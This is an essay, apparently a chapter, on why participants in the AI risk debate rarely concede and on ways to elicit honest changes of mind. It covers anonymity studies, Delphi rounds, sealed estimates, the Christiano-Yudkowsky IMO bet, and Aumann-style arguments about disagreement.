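In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes varied how much an observer saw of a committee's work. Members of small committees each received some private information about the right decision, discussed it and voted, and they had an incentive to look competent to the observer. In one version, the observer saw only the committee's decision. In another, the observer also saw the individual votes, and in a third, the discussion as well.

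Transparency made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both when they talked and when they voted. Participants still revealed more under transparency than the theory had predicted, so some people speak frankly even when it could hurt them. Unlike the Fed study, the experiment didn't have the problem of other changes happening at the same time. But its participants had no careers at stake, and someone who holds one piece of information is in a different position from an author who has defended a view for 20 years.

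Secrecy does not always produce more agreement. In a 1985 study by Norbert Kerr and Robert MacCoun, mock juries of three, six or twelve people voted either by a show of hands or by secret ballot. The juries that voted secretly were more likely to deadlock.

The difference depends on what the audience wants. In a jury room, the other jurors want the holdout to give in so that everyone can go home. A secret ballot protects the holdout from that pressure, so it prevents some insincere concessions. In a public debate on AI, many in the audience want their speaker to hold firm, so privacy would protect a speaker who concedes. Privacy should therefore make concessions more common in debates where speakers would otherwise face their supporters, and less common in meetings where everyone wants consensus. In both settings, the concessions people do make should be more sincere.

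A secret ballot also lets people avoid explaining their votes. A juror who has misunderstood the evidence can keep voting the same way without anyone knowing whom to ask about it.

### Anonymous rounds

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer a question separately, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons without names, and then answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Experts can change their minds by sending in a new number, without having to tell an opponent that he was right.

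In an early test, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360.

Those experts moved a long way in a few weeks, but their answers couldn't be checked, so their agreement doesn't show that they became more accurate. In a 1999 paper, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies in which the answers could be checked. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

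Anonymity doesn't stop people from conforming. The students behind partitions in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment still made about six errors in agreement with a false majority. An expert who puts AI risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 25% might both move towards a group median of 3% just because they had seen it. Both would appear to have conceded, though neither had heard a new argument. Organisers can reduce the problem by passing on reasons without numbers, or by holding back some of the feedback, as Lukyanov proposes.

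A Delphi exercise on extinction would be unlikely to bring the two camps together, because the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project already used aliases and repeated estimates, and the camps remained far apart. The method's anonymity also makes participants less accountable. Readers of the final report cannot use a participant's poor record to discount her careless answer, or ask what she knew about the subject.

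### Sealed estimates before and after a debate

A debate organiser could ask each speaker to write down a probability in private before the debate and again afterwards. This would reveal changes like the one from 20% to 12%, which a speaker can make without changing anything they say in public. Organisers have often polled audiences this way, but audience polls don't help explain why speakers stay silent about their own changes of mind.

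Publishing the figures with names would restore the pressure the envelope was meant to remove. In a debate between two people, publishing only the average would let each speaker work out the other's number from her own. An organiser would do better to collect estimates from, say, 20 debates and publish how many of the 40 speakers changed their estimates, in which direction and how far. Even then, a speaker would have to trust the organiser not to leak her answers.

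Asking speakers for an estimate before the debate may itself make them less likely to change it afterwards. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing an answer down made students much less likely to abandon it. To check for this effect, the organiser could ask a randomly chosen half of the speakers for an estimate only after the debate. If their final estimates differed from those of the speakers who had answered twice, the first question would have affected the result.

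*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) proposes a more elaborate compromise for panels of experts. Each expert submits a sealed yes-or-no assessment under her own name. Each also leans toward one answer, for example because her employer or source of funding makes it more comfortable. After the assessments are locked, an auditor could publish everyone's leaning, nobody's, or only the number of experts who lean each way.

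In their model, the expert most wants to follow uncomfortable evidence when the auditor publishes only the number of experts with each leaning. They calculate the gain in reputation from doing so in a large panel where almost everyone else follows their leaning. The gain is 5 when the auditor publishes this count, 4 when the auditor hides all the leanings, and 1 when the auditor publishes each expert's leaning. Publishing each expert's leaning gives the smallest gain because people then excuse wrong answers. If everyone knows that an expert's employer favours "safe" and she wrongly answers "safe", they attribute her answer to the employer and think no worse of her ability.

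The count still lets outsiders interpret the panel's reports. Suppose 57 of 100 experts say that a technology is dangerous. If nobody knows the experts' leanings, that number could easily reflect the mix of leanings on the panel. If the auditor reveals that 60 of the 100 lean towards "dangerous", at least three of those 60 must have reported against their leaning, so outsiders learn that some of the evidence pointed the other way.

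Lukyanov and Salakhov warn that a count cannot hide experts' leanings if outsiders can already guess them from public affiliations. That rules the method out for Pinker, Yudkowsky and most other well-known people in the AI debate, but it might work for a large panel of less familiar researchers. The main results also depend on someone eventually verifying the answer, so the method is better suited to questions about what AI systems will be able to do in two years than to questions about extinction.

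### Forecasts fixed in advance

If a forecast has a date and a clear test, the forecaster can concede when the date arrives by reporting the result, without having to admit that her opponent argued better.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed an event, Christiano said his view was about conditions too unlike the present world. Yudkowsky admitted that his own view was just as hard to test, because he thought the future was mostly unpredictable. They also discussed how machine translation would look in 2024, and found that they expected roughly the same thing.

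Their best candidate was the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest where school students attempt six very hard problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. An AI built before the contest would have to win a gold medal in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under time limits like the students'. Christiano also gave a separate forecast for the hardest problem and a rule for identifying it.

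| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | No |

Yudkowsky first said "at least 16%". Christiano pressed him to name a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for being right, since a higher number would also count against him more if he was wrong. After an email to Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

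The scoring follows from Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, they would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano first recommended this rule, then withdrew the recommendation because neither man had thought about the question for very long. A commenter suggested that a sensible observer would shift by about 5% rather than a factor of two.

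Christiano also wrote down how a medal would change his own mind. His probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. To be consistent, he would also have had to lower the 25% to just under 24% if the years passed without a medal. Publishing these figures in 2022 made it much harder for him to say later that the result had never mattered to him.

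In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that both had used general-purpose language models without outside tools, and that traders on prediction markets had considered gold unlikely that year. Both models solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth, which only six of the 630 human contestants fully solved, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

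Christiano's definition of the hardest problem had already mattered a year earlier. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which very few students managed. But his rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, because problem 6 was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics, and the systems failed to solve problem 3. Without a rule written in 2022, the two sides could have kept arguing about whether the systems had solved the hardest problem.

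Traders on the prediction site Manifold had set up a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that would pay out if either man acknowledged success. One trader feared that a forecaster would admit to losing under the exact terms of the bet but claim to have been right in substance. Others argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano told them that the AI had to exist before the contest. After the 2025 result, a commenter on his original post reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

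The format did produce a concession from Christiano, who had publicly called the event unlikely, but he conceded only that it had happened. He had said that a medal in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction by a smaller amount, but did not say how much smaller. His estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year dates from November 2026, when a great deal else had happened in AI, so we can't tell from it how much the medal contributed.

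Making the better forecast may also have little to do with understanding the subject. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. With slightly different problems, the same systems could have missed gold, and Christiano would have got the credit. A former medallist had warned in 2022 that a medal could depend on luck in this way, noting that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 points without being remotely able to solve problem 6.

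A bet between two people also shows only which of them was less wrong. One commenter gave gold a 30% chance, almost twice Yudkowsky's figure, and the Manifold market was still at 40% after a sceptical trader bet it down from 58%. On this question, the commenter and the market both deserve more credit than either famous participant.

Recording a forecast can help people concede even without an opponent. When Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's gold medal, he recalled that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor had made him forecast AI's progress in mathematics. He had predicted a score of 30% on a much easier test by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. Admitting this was painless because he had just helped to prove himself wrong, but without the old forecast he might have remembered being less sceptical.

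How others react still matters. One person remarked that the medal was not an update "for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker replied that the phrase only belittles people who change their minds in response to evidence. Mowshowitz quoted the exchange to support his view that the results should change people's minds. Sixteen months later, he asked why others had waited for METR's report before updating. He explained what they could have noticed sooner, so his complaint had more substance than the remark about paying attention, but a commentator deciding whether to announce a change of mind might find the two equally discouraging.

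The most serious limit on bets is that they can settle only some kinds of question. Christiano said that the Olympiad had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields. When the result came, one reader of the original post wrote that they had lost track of which views had produced the disagreement. Yudkowsky had suggested other events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano proposed to pay once the end looked too close for four more years of progress, and admitted that this was an unsatisfying time for Yudkowsky to collect.

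## What can a listener infer when nobody concedes?

Bets can't settle whether AI will cause human extinction, so a listener's only evidence is often a debate in which neither side conceded. How much the listener can infer from that about the debaters' beliefs depends on how often people who change their minds say so.

Suppose a debate has a 30% chance of materially changing a debater's view, for example by doubling or halving her odds on the main question. Smaller shifts, which she may never express, don't count. Suppose also that 2% of debaters whose views don't change this much make an important concession anyway, out of politeness or confusion. The table shows what happens to 1,000 debaters in two imaginary worlds.

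| | Those who move concede 20% of the time | Those who move concede 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Moved and conceded | 60 | 270 |
| Moved and did not concede | 240 | 30 |
| Did not move but conceded | 14 | 14 |
| Did not move and did not concede | 686 | 686 |
| Chance that a debater who did not concede had moved | 26% | 4% |
| Chance that a debater who conceded had moved | 81% | 95% |

In the first world, a debater's silence only slightly lowers the chance that they changed their mind, from 30% to 26%. In the second, it lowers the chance from 30% to 4%. Silence is weaker evidence in the first world because debaters who change their minds are less likely to admit it there.

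In both cases, though, silence lowers a listener's estimate of the chance that a debater has changed their mind. She can reasonably still think that the debater might have, but she can't treat the silence itself as a sign that the debater is hiding something.

How much a listener can infer from a concession depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of debaters who haven't moved will concede anyway. In a community that praises people for admitting error, perhaps 10% of them would concede something that sounds important. In the first world, the chance that a debater who conceded had moved would then fall from 81% to 46%.

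The number of concessions can be the same whether many people move and few admit it or few move and most admit it. In the first world, 74 of the 1,000 debaters concede. If only 61 debaters had moved and 90% of those had said so, the total would again be about 74. To tell these cases apart, a listener needs evidence from outside the debates, such as confidential estimates. The small shifts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project suggest that 30% may be too high for people who already know the arguments.

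Most listeners care more about whether an argument was good than about what a debater privately thinks of it. Suppose a strong argument changes the minds of half the people who hear it, a weak one changes the minds of a tenth, and a listener starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be strong or weak. If people who change their minds concede 20% of the time, a debater's failure to concede lowers the probability that the argument was strong from 50% to 48%. Even if they concede 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 38%. The listener would usually learn more by examining the argument.

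### "You only think that because you're committed to it"

A listener can also try to explain a debater's firmness by her motives, as people do with both camps. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, dismissed predictions of extinction with the words "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, alleged that industry insiders and political groups wanted AI left unregulated and so were promoting attacks on those who warn about it, but acknowledged that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

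Alexander calls Pinker stubborn, but the charge of commitment can be made just as easily against Alexander. He co-wrote AI 2027, as Pinker points out, so he also has a public position to protect.

Evidence against one motive can support another. In reply to people who think AI companies invent the danger for profit, Alexander argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. This is good evidence against a financial motive, but people who have given the same warning for many years are also the most likely to be committed to it.

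Knowing what caused a belief does not settle whether it is true. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who said that going to Oxford rather than Harvard was part of why he accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Unlike the memory, his choice of university is not evidence for or against what he believed. Noticing its influence might reasonably have made him less confident, but the arguments he learned at Oxford may still have been good.

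*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what someone tells us by attributing a bias to them. This can be sensible when listeners have only the person's word. If a sceptic would have called the risk low whatever the evidence, listeners learn nothing about the risk from her saying so and should return to their earlier estimate. They have no reason to conclude that the risk is high. If the sceptic also gives an argument, such as that even a very intelligent AI would have to learn about the world through slow experiments, listeners can assess the argument without trusting her.

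Attributing every objection to an opponent's public commitments can also let a person avoid answering any of them. He can call a concession a tactic and a refusal to concede stubbornness, so nothing his opponent does will count against his explanation.

Personal criticism can accompany argument. In his October letter, Alexander answered Pinker's arguments before calling Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be increased indefinitely. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will pass humans at some point. Whether that reply is correct doesn't depend on either man's motives.

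Gary Marcus was similarly careful about an opponent's credibility. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's warning that humanity might be gone within five years. But he also defended Coxon against false claims about his time at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus valued Coxon's resignation posts as evidence of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, but distinguished that evidence from claims outside Coxon's expertise.

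An accusation of commitment is most useful when it implies something a listener can check. If a debater tells colleagues that the risk is 15% and audiences that it is 1%, the 1% figure is probably not her best estimate, and listeners should give it little weight. They should still ask about innocent explanations. Hinton's two figures, for example, differed because one took account of what other people thought.

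Listeners can also learn from how a debater's reasons change. Suppose she said in 2022 that the risk was low because AI would never be able to do original mathematics, and now says it is equally low for an unrelated reason, without mentioning the first. Listeners then have some evidence that she reached the conclusion before she had the reasons, though the new reason could still be a good one.

### When standing firm is reasonable

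People can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree widely because they started from different assumptions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and her opponent puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that they agree is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 0.3% and her opponent to 50%. The gap between them has doubled, from about 25 percentage points to about 50, though neither has made a mistake.

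The opponent's odds were 333 times the sceptic's before the news, and they still are. That ratio won't change as long as the two agree on how strongly each new piece of evidence points one way or the other. To reach similar probabilities, they would need overwhelming evidence or a reason to reconsider where they started.

Some evidence is also hard to put into words. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen disagreed with David Lewis about free will, although he considered Lewis formidable and knew that Lewis understood all the same arguments. Van Inwagen suggested that he might have an insight he couldn't communicate. An engineer who has trained AI models for ten years may similarly have a sense of how they fail that she can't turn into an argument. She would be wrong to discard it just because an opponent argues better. But her opponent may have an equally private sense that she is mistaken, and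 a listener has no way to compare the two.

A third defence is that a group may reason better if its members argue for opposite sides. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed that human reasoning serves to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. People do badly on many standard reasoning tasks, but according to the paper they handle the same problems skilfully in a real argument. They try to support their own views, though, rather than find the truth.

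This one-sidedness needn't harm the group. Discover's *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?* explains that people seem to be biased mainly when they produce arguments and much less when they evaluate them. Each person can then do the easier job of finding one option's advantages and the others' flaws, and the group can still settle on the best answer. A Times Higher Education review of a later book by Mercier and Sperber says their theory predicts that people will be lazy about their own reasoning but sceptical, "not pig-headed", about other people's.

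The evolutionary part of the theory is disputed. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* argues that the theory depends on an advantage in getting others to believe whatever you already believe, and that no such advantage exists. This objection is weaker against the idea that advocates can usefully divide the work, which could be true however human reasoning evolved.

In a 1990 paper, the philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related argument about science. Suppose ten researchers can try two approaches to a problem. If all ten work on the better approach, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem. If eight work on the better approach and two on the worse one, the eight have a 55% chance and the two have a 25% chance. The chance that at least one approach works is then about 66%, so the field does better if two people persist with an approach that looks worse.

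Neither of those two researchers has to believe that their approach is the better one, just as a lawyer can press a client's case without giving a false estimate of the chance of winning. So the division of labour justifies a debater in looking hard for the best sceptical or concerned arguments, but not in saying 0.1% if she thinks 3%. It also works only if the public hears both sides. If sceptical readers follow only sceptical writers, nobody weighs the arguments against each other to correct for the advocates' bias.

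### The case against agreeing to disagree

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, judge people who stand firm much more harshly. Hanson is the same Hanson who debated Yudkowsky. They start from a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It applies to two people with the same "prior", which means that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. If two such people have common knowledge of their credences in a claim, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

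A small example shows why an opinion alone can be informative. Two fair coins have landed heads, and Ann has seen only the first while Ben has seen only the second. Each announces a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so each now knows that the other saw heads. Both then raise their estimate to 100%, though neither has described any evidence or moved towards a compromise.

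On this reasoning, a sceptic learns something when a well-informed opponent hears her out and still puts the risk at 25%. The opponent may know things that she does not, or may have reasoned better about the facts they share. If she only wants to be right, she has no good reason to give her own impression more weight just because it is hers.

The theory implies that if John says a car is six years old and Mary says three, Mary should not be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below three. Cowen and Hanson point out that in practice she can usually predict it will be above three. Anyone who follows the AI debate could make the same kind of prediction about Pinker and Alexander.

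Aumann's argument assumes that the two people are honest truth-seekers, know each other's opinions and share a prior. Cowen and Hanson report that later results relax much of what the proof assumes. The two people don't need to know each other's exact estimates, and a small chance that one of them has misunderstood or is lying allows only a small difference between those estimates. They may even be full of biases, provided that some part of each mind tries to correct for those biases. But if their priors differ, they can disagree forever.

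Cowen and Hanson therefore ask what priors people have. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. If people assume without much evidence that they reason better than others, each side will blame a disagreement on the other's mistakes. People criticise this habit in others, so by their own standards they should not have it. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest in that sense, though they accept that most people believe what they say.

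"Are Disagreements Honest?", by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, adds that academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with each other. The paper's acknowledgements thank Yudkowsky for comments. Four years later, he and Hanson began their long public dispute.

The theorem itself requires more than it seems to. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof:

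- Both people commonly know which prior they share.
- They commonly know that each updates on it by the standard rule.
- They commonly know that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it.
- They commonly know that each updates only on truths.

Lederman constructs examples in which two people share a prior, follow the rule and meet the other conditions, but lack common knowledge of one of these facts. They can have common knowledge that their credences differ. Scientists who have argued for decades might be in that position without being irrational.

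Cowen and Hanson could reply that small doubts of this kind should produce only small disagreements. In the dispute over AI, though, many people have large doubts about whether their opponents weigh evidence fairly, and large doubts permit large disagreements. Accusing an opponent of bias therefore also lets the accuser keep her own view. Cowen and Hanson would then ask why she is so sure that her opponent is the biased one.

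Disagreement based on different starting assumptions is also open to question. If chance gave the sceptic her assumptions and could just as easily have given her the opponent's, it is unclear why she should trust her own. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Hanson's formal version of this argument and calls it "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. The sceptic might also answer that her assumptions did not come from chance, because she formed them by watching earlier predictions of disaster fail. In that case, they rest on evidence she can show her opponent.

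Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but rejects a general rule of moving towards the views of people who disagree with you. He once spent about two months on a teaching script although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised against writing one, and it failed badly when someone used it. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and became reluctant to disagree with her. He is not this reluctant with everyone, because he thinks some people reason better than others and that he can often tell who does. When Yudkowsky made a similar argument, Hanson replied that people are far too quick to decide the other side is obviously wrong.

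A record of past success could help a listener decide whose opinion deserves more weight, but nobody has one on extinction. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as strong emotion, a personal stake in the answer, or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. They advise people to disagree only with those who show these signs more strongly than they do themselves, but warn that a self-deceived person will tend to pick whichever signs count against an opponent.
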